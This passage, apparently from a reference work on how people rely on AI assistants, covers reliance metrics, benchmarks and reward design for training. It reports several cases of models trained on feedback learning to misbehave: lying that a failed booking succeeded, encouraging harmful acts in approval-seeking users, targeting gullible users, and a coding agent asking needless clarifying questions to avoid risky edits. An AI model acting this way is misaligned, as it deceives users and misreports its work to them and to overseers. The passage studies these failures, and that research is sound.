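| Ideal score (*R*) | 100 | 100 |
| Best score at the user's switch rate (*M*) | 95 | 80 |
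| Actual score (*S*) | 65 | 60 |
| Reliance loss | 5 | 20 |
| Discrimination loss | 30 | 20 |

Since *N* is 60, dividing by 40 gives A a reliance loss of 12.5% and a discrimination loss of 75%. Both of B's losses are 50%. A switches about as often as they should but often in the wrong cases, while B would gain a lot by switching more.

The last row does not show that B is the better judge of advice. B's discrimination loss is smaller because B switched less often, which left less room for loss. Switching 65 times at random would give 53 correct decisions on average, and switching 40 times at random would give 48. Each user made 12 more correct decisions than random switching at the same rate would give.

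Someone with a large reliance loss may need to know how accurate the assistant is overall, while someone with a large discrimination loss needs to know where it tends to fail. Guo and colleagues accept that a remedy for one loss will probably affect the other.

Guo and colleagues' framework changes the interpretation of some earlier experiments. In one, people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations didn't improve their results, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did rely on it more than the ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions.

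In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from considering the human answer, so no explanation could have made the pair much better than the AI alone. Telling people how accurate the AI was still reduced their discrimination loss compared with showing them a heatmap of influential words.

The framework is harder to apply outside a worked example, because nobody knows the true odds in each case. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper limit for the ideal score by treating the recorded outcomes as known, and a lower limit by grouping similar cases. They also assume that people choose between two answers, so the framework doesn't cover a user who combines the assistant's plan with their own idea for a cheaper one.

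### When researchers call reliance trust

Raees and Papangelis found that researchers often use "appropriate trust" to mean appropriate reliance, and that some call following advice "demonstrated trust". Schemmer and colleagues mention two papers that define appropriate trust as the behaviour of following an AI's correct recommendations and rejecting its incorrect ones. According to Guo and colleagues, researchers in the experiment comparing accuracy figures with heatmaps also measured trust by how often people accepted the AI's recommendations.

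The insurance user says they distrust AI but relies on it anyway. If researchers count accepting a recommendation as trust, this user trusts AI by definition, and their remark must be a mistake. Researchers who measure trust this way can never find the gap between what people say and what they do.

Trust questionnaires can also mislead researchers who treat them as a measure of reliance. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, highlights raised the rate of switching to correct advice by nine percentage points, but average trust was about 4.4 out of 7 with or without them. In the fact-checking experiment described earlier, trust only modestly predicted how often people followed the AI's verdict. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people's ratings of their own reliance accounted for only 7% of the variation in how often they used an AI's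 explanations.

Ten of the 22 experiments in the review took what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view and counted every case, including those in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. Suppose user A and the assistant had begun with the same wrong answer in 60 more cases, and A had kept it every time. A's over-reliance would be 80% by the traditional measure but still 50% by Schemmer and colleagues' approach. The traditional measure counts mistakes that A would have made alone as effects of the assistant's influence.

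The insurance user never chooses a plan themselves, so there is no disagreement to count. In 20 of the 22 experiments, people answered first, but few people do that when they delegate. A company could ask a random sample of willing users to pick a plan before seeing the assistant's, then use their disagreements with it to estimate how much everyone else gains or loses by delegating.

But making people answer first may change how they rely on advice. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's came closer to the right amount of reliance than those who saw the AI's prediction from the start, though they were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. The sample might therefore overstate how well the company's other users rely on the assistant.

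### Testing the assistant

The measures so far describe users, but a designer also needs to know what the assistant does when a user tries to hand it an important decision. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests this by scoring assistants on how well they support a person's ability to shape their own future. It has six parts, each with 500 messages from simulated users. The scores are averages across 20 models.

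| Part of the test | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Clarifying Questions | Leaves out a crucial fact | 12.8% |
| Avoid Value Manipulation | Holds an unusual value that conflicts with money or convenience | 41.6% |
| Correct Misinformation | Includes one false statement in a paragraph | 30.7% |
| Defer Important Decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 38.7% |
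| Encourage Learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 30.5% |
| Maintain Social Boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 37.2% |

The language model GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 candidate messages for each part, following written instructions and a few examples. It then rated them, and Sturgeon and colleagues kept 500 that were good and varied. Another model, o3, scored each assistant's replies by starting at 10 and subtracting points for each listed fault. To check these scores, Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people rate 900 of the replies. The scores from o3 agreed with the average human rating more closely than individual people's ratings did, and agreement was strongest on Defer Important Decisions.

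Scores on Defer Important Decisions ranged from 2.1% for a small OpenAI model to 80.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anthropic's models averaged 60.7% and OpenAI's averaged 21.2%. A typical reply expressed some hesitation but still ended with a recommendation. These models came out between February 2024 and June 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to the assistants people use now.

A high score also isn't necessarily good. An assistant loses eight of its ten points if it makes the decision or pushes strongly for one option, so one that picked a health plan as requested would score at most 20%, however accurate it was. An assistant that left the decision to the user but miscalculated the yearly costs could lose no points for the error. Sturgeon and colleagues argue that an assistant shouldn't make a consequential decision after a single message with limited details. Their argument is persuasive for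 their example of a woman with breast cancer who asks an assistant to choose her surgery, but less so for an insurance form, where the assistant has the plan documents and the user can change the answer before submitting it.

The simulated users also differ from the insurance user in what they say about trusting AI. The instructions for writing their messages call for exhaustion and self-doubt, and suggest including reasons for trusting AI more than people. The woman with cancer tells the assistant that she trusts it. The instructions never call for a user who delegates while expressing distrust, so the test can't show how an assistant would respond to one.

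### A test with paired messages

A better test for this purpose would change one detail of a message at a time and see whether the assistant's behaviour changes. The version below is this reference's own proposal, so it has no results yet. Each scenario has four details with two settings each:

- The user writes either "I don't trust AI" or a neutral remark of similar length, such as "It's been a long week".
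- The user either asks the assistant to pick a plan and complete the form, or asks which plan it would suggest.
- An error about the doctor would cost either $200 or $2,000.
- The insurer's directory is either clear, so that the assistant misreads it 5% of the time, or confusing, so that it misreads it 20% of the time.

Applying the 16 combinations to 50 scenarios gives 800 messages, or 400 pairs for each detail. The tester must first measure the error rates by giving each assistant many similar directories with known answers. Otherwise the test would compare messages that merely look easy with messages that look hard.

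The tester needs the neutral remark to tell whether an assistant is responding to the distrust or just to an extra sentence. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.9% on asking clarifying questions, far higher than any other model, but Sturgeon and colleagues found that its score dropped after almost any addition to the message, even a word limit.

Whoever scores the replies should record plain facts, such as whether the assistant picked a plan, completed the form or asked the user to phone the doctor. They should see only the reply, so that the user's remark can't influence the score. The three positions on how an assistant should treat a distrustful user lead to different predictions:

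| Change to the message | Acting on what users do | Acting on what users say | Acting on warranted reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding "I don't trust AI" | No change | Leaves the choice to the user and gives more reasons | Adds an invitation to explain the distrust |
| Asking it to pick, not suggest | Completes the form | Completes it only if the user hasn't voiced distrust | Completes the form |
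| Making an error more costly | Little change | Little change | More likely to ask for a phone call |
| Making an error more likely | Mentions the uncertainty | Points to the uncertain source | More likely to ask for a phone call |

Suppose an assistant suggests the phone call in 70% of replies to users who voice distrust and 30% of replies to other users. Suppose also that the rate is 50% both when the directory is clear and when it is confusing. Comparing the pairs would show that the assistant responds to voiced distrust but not to its own chance of error. Anyone who read only a few of its conversations would miss this and think the assistant was careful.

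Averages alone could miss this. If the call costs $20 of effort and catches 60% of errors, it is worth making under the rule for when to check in three of the four combinations of loss and error rate. The exception is a $200 loss with a clear directory. An assistant that always suggested the call would be right in three of the four without considering anything about the situation.

The tester should also vary what the user distrusts. If the user says "I don't trust you to get my medicines right", the assistant should show the relevant line in the list of covered drugs. If the user says "I don't trust companies with my data", it should leave the identity fields blank. An assistant that answered both with the same paragraph about its limitations would be reacting to the word "trust" rather than to the user's specific concern.

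### What simulated users can't show

The paired test scores only the assistant's reply, so it can use invented messages, but it can't show whether the user then phones the doctor or makes a better choice. Having a language model play the user wouldn't reliably show this either, because language models have their own gap between their stated views of algorithms and their choices.

Bo, Mok and Anderson, in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, asked eight models in mid-2024 to rate their trust in a human expert and an algorithm on 27 tasks, from flying a plane to recommending music. On a scale of 1 to 100, every model gave the human a higher average rating, by between 5 and 31 points. The models then saw ten predictions from each adviser, with the outcomes, and had to bet $100 on one adviser. One adviser was right 90% of the time and the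 other 50%, and the algorithm was the better one in half the cases. The models bet on the algorithm about 70% of the time when the task was predicting student performance. Five of the eight models were, on every task tested, more likely to pick the better adviser when it was the algorithm.

In the original betting experiment, people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes tended to avoid it, even when it was better than the human. The models tended to choose the algorithm, so they imitate people who distrust AI and use it anyway less well than it first appears. The models also rated trust without seeing any record of performance but placed bets after seeing one, so this difference in information may explain part of the apparent inconsistency between their ratings and their bets.

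A company that used simulated users to predict reliance could therefore get a plausible answer for the wrong reasons. It would do better to compare assistants using simulated messages, then test the most promising versions with real people who face consequences for their choices.

### Decisions without an answer key

Every measure based on disagreement, except the switch rate, requires knowing which answer was right, and personal and moral decisions often have no right answer. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday or prepare for a work presentation. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma, and a questionnaire about the participant's values determined what each adviser recommended and why.

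People most often preferred to consult the adviser that appealed to their values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. It received 40% of choices, compared with about 30% for the adviser that matched both their values and their likely decision. People may welcome a challenge from someone who understands them, or the questionnaire may have predicted their decisions poorly, since the same value can support either option. Counting how often they switched to the adviser's recommendation wouldn't show which explanation is right, and there would be no correct answer against which to judge a switch as over-reliance.

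Park and colleagues asked participants about using the same advisers for new tasks. Participants chose no adviser 12% of the time when the task was to give advice, and 38% of the time when it was to act on their behalf. The tasks were hypothetical, and people might delegate more readily with a deadline approaching. Still, willingness to ask an AI for advice is weak evidence of willingness to let it decide, so a measure of reliance should record the two separately.

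A company can measure only some parts of the insurance user's decision. One is whether a plan covers the doctor, which has a correct answer. At the end of the year, the company could also use the customer's medical bills, with their permission, to calculate what each plan would have cost. It should do this across many customers, because a plan that was the best choice in November can turn out badly for someone who breaks a leg in March. The bills don't show whether keeping the doctor was worth an extra $400. The company could ask the customer that after a year with the plan, and compare the answer with what they said when they enrolled.

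## What to reward in training

A company that can measure how well people rely on its assistant can also train the assistant to raise that measure. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, each answer gets a score, called a reward, and training makes answers like the highest-scoring ones more likely. Since people can't score millions of answers, they usually compare a smaller number in pairs. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and scores the rest.

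*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes reward hacking, a weakness of this method. A reward model can be accurate on average and still overrate certain answers, and training pushes the assistant towards those answers because they score highest. This can produce repetitive, wordy or exaggerated replies that people dislike.

The choice of reward also commits a company to a position on distrustful users, even if nobody there has thought about them.

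### Acceptance and return visits

The easiest signal to collect is whether users accept what the assistant offers. Rewarding acceptance favors acting on what users do, whatever they say about AI, because each acceptance counts as proof that the user wanted the suggestion.

The code editor Cursor suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the company trains the model on these decisions. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns an average of 0.75*p* − 0.25(1−*p*) = *p* − 0.25. The reward therefore favors showing a suggestion only when its estimated chance of acceptance is above 25%.

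The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. That works out to about the same number of accepted suggestions, with fewer interruptions. Acceptance is a reasonable signal here because programmers can read the suggestion and often soon find out whether the code works.

How often users accept suggestions can be a misleading measure, even in programming. GitHub first optimised its Copilot assistant for acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company now also counts how many accepted characters stay in the code. An early version of its reinforcement learning still produced long completions full of unnecessary comments, which GitHub had to penalise.

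An insurance assistant could get more of its recommendations accepted by suggesting last year's plan or a well-known insurer, which people might accept without much thought. It could also do this by leaving out its doubts about the doctor. Rewarding return visits is no safer, because a user who unknowingly overpays every year has no reason to leave.

### Ratings given in the moment

A thumbs-up records only what a user says about an answer they have just read. Training on ratings therefore follows a narrow version of the second position, which is to act on what users say. If the insurance user liked the reply, their general distrust of AI has no effect on the reward.

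Meta has tested training its Meta AI chatbot on the hearts that users can put on replies. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict these hearts and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. They then compared three versions of the chatbot, each on at least a million prompts from users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
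|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (baseline) | None (baseline) | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | Up 9.7% | Down 4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | Up 28% | Down 16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart as they finish a pleasant conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones. Users put hearts on only about one message in a thousand, so the 28% increase came to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages.

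Unwanted goodbyes are mostly harmless, but *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) reports much worse behaviour in models trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant's ticket-booking tool failed, which users couldn't see. They gave poor ratings when told about the error, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In another, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence in users who wanted approval.

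Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the second setting easy to manipulate. The model learned to recognise these users and gave them harmful advice, while behaving well with everyone else.

Mixing in safety training, even as 75% of the data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the assistant instead discouraged users from booking, which is harder to detect.

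The users in these experiments were language models following instructions, and Williams and colleagues accept that some of the feedback was unrealistic. But the thumbs-up ratings in the Claude conversations described earlier suggest that real people also sometimes reward bad advice.

The booking experiment resembles the insurance case. An assistant that failed to submit the enrolment form could earn a thumbs-up by saying it had succeeded, and the user might not find out until they needed a doctor. A model that can recognise gullible users could presumably recognise distrustful ones too. It might learn to admit uncertainty only to people who say they distrust AI, and this wouldn't show up in the average rating.

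### Preferences stated apart from use

A company can instead ask people, when they aren't in the middle of a task, what they want. This builds a fuller version of the second position into the assistant, because it gives what people say priority over what they do.

The best test comes from social media. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) reports a February 2023 study that collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users. One set was the first ten that Twitter's algorithm had chosen, mainly by predicting what the user would engage with. The other was the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. For each tweet, users said whether they wanted to see others like it.

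Overall, users liked the algorithm's choices only slightly more than the most recent tweets, and they liked its political choices less. Yet Twitter's experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. The algorithm also selected tweets that were angrier and more hostile towards political opponents.

Milli and colleagues then built a feed from the ten tweets each user most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 that user had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. It was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the user's political opponents, and less hostile because it dropped attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. There may have been little civil disagreement among so few tweets, and a variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided most of the problem.

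People's stated preferences can therefore include a wish to hear only from their own side. They can also reflect how people would like to behave more than what helps them. In a survey, the insurance user might say that AI should always show its sources and leave the final choice to them. A model could score well on that survey by adding links that nobody opens and handing every form back to the user, even on the night enrolment closes.

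### Judgement after the outcome

Most training uses judgements people make before they know how the advice turned out. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that training should also account for how those judgements change, because people struggle to evaluate options whose effects they haven't experienced.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, offer a way to do this without waiting. When someone rates advice immediately, they have to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences the prediction. A model can therefore earn a better rating by making people too optimistic. Liang and colleagues remove this incentive by simulating the outcome first:

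1. A simulated customer asks a chatbot about three products whose features only the chatbot can see.
2. The customer decides whether to buy one.
3. Another model works out what happens next. For example, the customer may discover that their new television lacks the 8K resolution they needed.
4. Only then does an evaluator rate the chatbot.

The chatbot can't improve the outcome by exaggerating, because the simulation doesn't depend on its claims. Even if the simulation contains errors, the chatbot has no reason to mislead the customer about them.

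Language models played the customers and evaluators during training. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with a chatbot trained on either immediate or hindsight ratings. They scored each decision 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something that didn't meet the shopper's requirement, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest product that did.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
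|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Decision score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people liked the two chatbots about equally. A company that looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the one that helped people more.

Hindsight ratings come close to the third position, acting on warranted reliance, and especially to its endorsement standard, because users judge the advice once they are better informed. But users may still lack important facts. Shoppers who bought nothing in this experiment learned nothing further, so a chatbot that wrongly put them off a good product might escape a low rating. A user choosing insurance could likewise give full marks to a plan that covered their doctor without learning that another plan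 would have covered the same doctor for $400 less. A simulation for training should therefore reveal how the rejected plans would have turned out. It should also run the year many times, so that the assistant doesn't earn a reward for luck.

Some effects are too slow for any of these methods to detect. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Google, gives the example of a year-long study of cancer specialists. AI made them more productive at first, but their expertise gradually declined. Simulating one purchase or one year of insurance wouldn't show whether users were losing judgement they needed elsewhere.

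### Weighing the two kinds of mistake

If the right answers are known, a company can reward good decisions directly. It then has to decide how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one. Call this ratio *w*. A user's loss is then:

Loss = right answers rejected + *w* × wrong answers accepted

In their 100 disagreements with the assistant, user A rejected 15 right answers and accepted 20 wrong ones, while the more distrustful user B rejected 30 and accepted 10. The table compares them with someone who always follows the assistant and someone who never does.

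| Weight (*w*) | User A | User B | Always follows | Never follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| 1.5 | 45 | 45 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | 75 | 60 | 120 | 60 |
| 5 | 115 | 80 | 200 | 60 |

The ranking reverses at the same weight as before, 1.5. Training would favour assistants that make users behave like A when the weight is below 1.5, and assistants that make users behave like B when it is above.

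The weight also determines how sure an assistant should be before a user follows it. With two options, following the assistant is better on average when its chance of being right is above *w*/(1+*w*), which is 50% at equal weights and 75% when *w* is 3. Cursor's simplified reward has the same structure. The penalty for a rejected suggestion is a third of the reward for an accepted one, so *w* is one third and the threshold is 25%.

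Counting mistakes this way ignores the effort it takes to avoid them. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) shows that people can over-rely on AI for rational reasons, even when they know how accurate it is. Suppose a right answer earns $10, a wrong one costs $10, and working out the answer alone takes effort worth $2. Someone who is right 80% of the time on their own should then accept advice from any AI that is right more than 70% of the time. A reward that ignored the $2 would train the assistant to make them work out the answer themselves.

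### Rewarding caution that nobody needs

When *w* is 3, user B does no better than someone who ignores the assistant, and when *w* is 5, that person does better than both A and B. At a weight of 5, an assistant could raise its reward by putting a frightening warning on every answer until people stopped listening. This would be sensible if accepting a wrong answer were five times as bad as rejecting a right one, but if the two mistakes were equally bad, it would raise A's loss from 35 to 60.

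Unnecessary caution can also come from a gap in the reward. Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, partly on the edits it makes. Because Composer couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written, it learned at one point to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, which would have looked like diligence to a user.

A company can discourage such questions by subtracting the value of the user's time from the assistant's reward. If phoning the doctor's office takes $20 worth of effort, the reward should fall by $20 whenever the assistant asks the user to call. The assistant then gains from suggesting a call only when it is likely to prevent a larger loss.

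### Who should choose the weight

The developer that trains the model has to choose how heavily to weight each kind of mistake, even if it weights them all equally. But no single weighting suits both recipes and health plans. An operator (a business that builds a product on the model) knows more about the task but may have a conflict of interest. For example, an insurance website that earns money from each enrolment would gain by counting missed enrolments heavily and bad ones lightly.

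The user bears the loss and knows how much it would hurt. Most people couldn't say how many times worse one mistake is than another, but they could say whether they would struggle to pay an unexpected $2,000 bill. The assistant can work out the rest from the plans. With the earlier figures, $2,000 for accepting bad advice and $400 for rejecting good advice, *w* is 5, or higher for someone with no savings.

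OpenAI ranks platform instructions first, then those of developers (called operators here), then those of users. This weight should follow a different order. The company that trains the model could set a default, and operators could raise it for dangerous tasks. But operators shouldn't be able to lower a weight the user has chosen, because the user bears the consequences of mistakes.

Setting a higher weight *w* for anyone who says they don't trust AI would usually be a mistake, because most distrust concerns how often the assistant is wrong, whereas *w* represents how bad a wrong answer is. The ratings that Srinivasan and Thomason collected, for example, measured how much people trusted the AI to help them with the task, not how bad an error would be for them. Doctors with low trust were also already rejecting too many correct diagnoses, and a higher *w* would have encouraged them to reject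 more.

It would also give the assistant a reason to change what users say. Suppose *w* is 3 for people who voice distrust and 1 for everyone else. If user A voiced distrust and the assistant talked them out of it, their recorded loss would fall from 75 to 35 even if their decisions got no better. The weight should therefore depend on facts the assistant can't influence, such as the size of the possible bill.

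Some remarks are about the cost of a mistake. A user who writes "I can't afford another bill like last year's" has given the assistant a good reason to weigh mistakes more heavily.

### Learning which kind of help to give

Even with the right weight, a company has to find out what kind of help leads to good decisions. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) trained a system to choose what help to give people who had to pick the better of two exercise programmes for a fictional person. For each question, the system could give no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or help only on request.

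The system learned from 142 people who had received these kinds of help largely at random. Its reward was:

*r* = (1−λ) × accuracy now + λ × accuracy later without help

Here λ, another weight that someone must choose, sets the importance of learning relative to immediate accuracy. One version of the system used λ = 0 and another used λ = 1. Both accounted for how much each person enjoyed difficult thinking.

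In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, those using the accuracy version made better decisions than those who always saw a recommendation and explanation. In the first experiment, people who enjoyed thinking got 75% right with the accuracy version, compared with 71% for the AI alone. Learning was harder to improve, and people learned more from the learning version than from the accuracy version only in the first experiment, and only if they didn't enjoy thinking.

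An important limitation of the accuracy result is that the system's input included whether the AI's recommendation was correct, so the system could learn to withhold wrong ones. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic. A real assistant would have to estimate whether its recommendation was correct.

They also found that explanations without a recommendation led to more over-reliance than the other kinds of help, but the version that taught people most in the first experiment often used them. A reward that penalised only over-reliance might therefore remove help that people learn from.

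A company could make better use of stated distrust by giving it to the system as information while keeping the reward the same for everyone. Training could then show whether distrustful users make better decisions with sources, reasons against the advice, or no special treatment. Srinivasan and Thomason point out that most adaptive systems respond to traits measured beforehand, whereas trust changes with use, so the company would need to update the information regularly.

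### Rewarding accurate confidence

An assistant that can accurately estimate how likely it is to be right can apply each user's weight without retraining. If *w* is 3, it can recommend a plan outright when that estimate is at least 75% and suggest a check when it is lower. Ordinary training doesn't encourage this. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) explains that a model rewarded only for correct answers has an incentive to guess when it is uncertain.

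A method called RLCR has the model state its confidence with each answer, then rewards both accuracy and honest confidence. A common measure of honest confidence is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score. A model that is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence has an average Brier score of 0.24, so its average reward is 0.36. If it states 95% confidence instead, its average Brier score rises to about 0.36 and its average reward falls to about 0.24.

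A model could get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence, so the reward for accuracy is necessary. With both parts, a model that reports its confidence honestly earns *p*² on average, where *p* is its chance of being right. Its best strategy is to give the answer it considers most likely to be right and state how likely that is. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the idea by also using the confidence the model expresses in its reasoning.

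The combined reward can still rise while answers get worse. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) reports that a small model's Brier score on competition maths problems generally improved throughout RLCR training, but its accuracy peaked early and then fell. If the overconfident model in the example became well calibrated but its accuracy fell to 55%, its reward would rise from 0.24 to about 0.30.

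Confidence rewards fit the third position well because they train the assistant to estimate its chance of error, which the rule for checking requires. They also don't depend on the user's approval, so the assistant gains nothing from flattery. But they need questions with known answers, so they can't teach an assistant whether keeping a doctor is worth $400.

### What companies have reason to reward

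Companies have several reasons to prefer signals that grow with use. Williams and colleagues note that user ratings are free, help companies personalise their products, and fit their commercial interests because satisfied users use a product more. Han and colleagues chose hearts as a signal partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. They list retention and trust as signals that future work could explore. Training a model to raise trust would reward it for reducing the insurance user's distrust, whether or not that distrust was justified.

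*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares ways of training a recommendation system, using measures such as how long people stay in the app and how much they watch. Training on users' behaviour raised time in the app by 0.30%, compared with 0.27% for training on a reward model. The paper argues that training on behaviour reduces the risk of reward hacking because behaviour reflects real preferences. This method does remove a reward model that the system could fool, but in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the models learned to manipulate the users themselves.

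Greed is only part of the reason assistants are trained on engagement. According to *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026), long-term benefits are delayed and hard to observe, so training relies on more plentiful substitutes, such as engagement. An assistant might get dozens of ratings from a user in a month but find out at most once a year how the user's health plan turned out.

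Commercial interests can also favour better signals. A shop whose chatbot left 64% of buyers with regrets would have many televisions returned. GitHub changed its measures after developers said the old ones didn't reflect their needs, and Cursor chose to show fewer suggestions. But while programmers notice bad suggestions quickly, people who buy health insurance often never notice a bad plan, so a company that trained on their ratings would hear few complaints.
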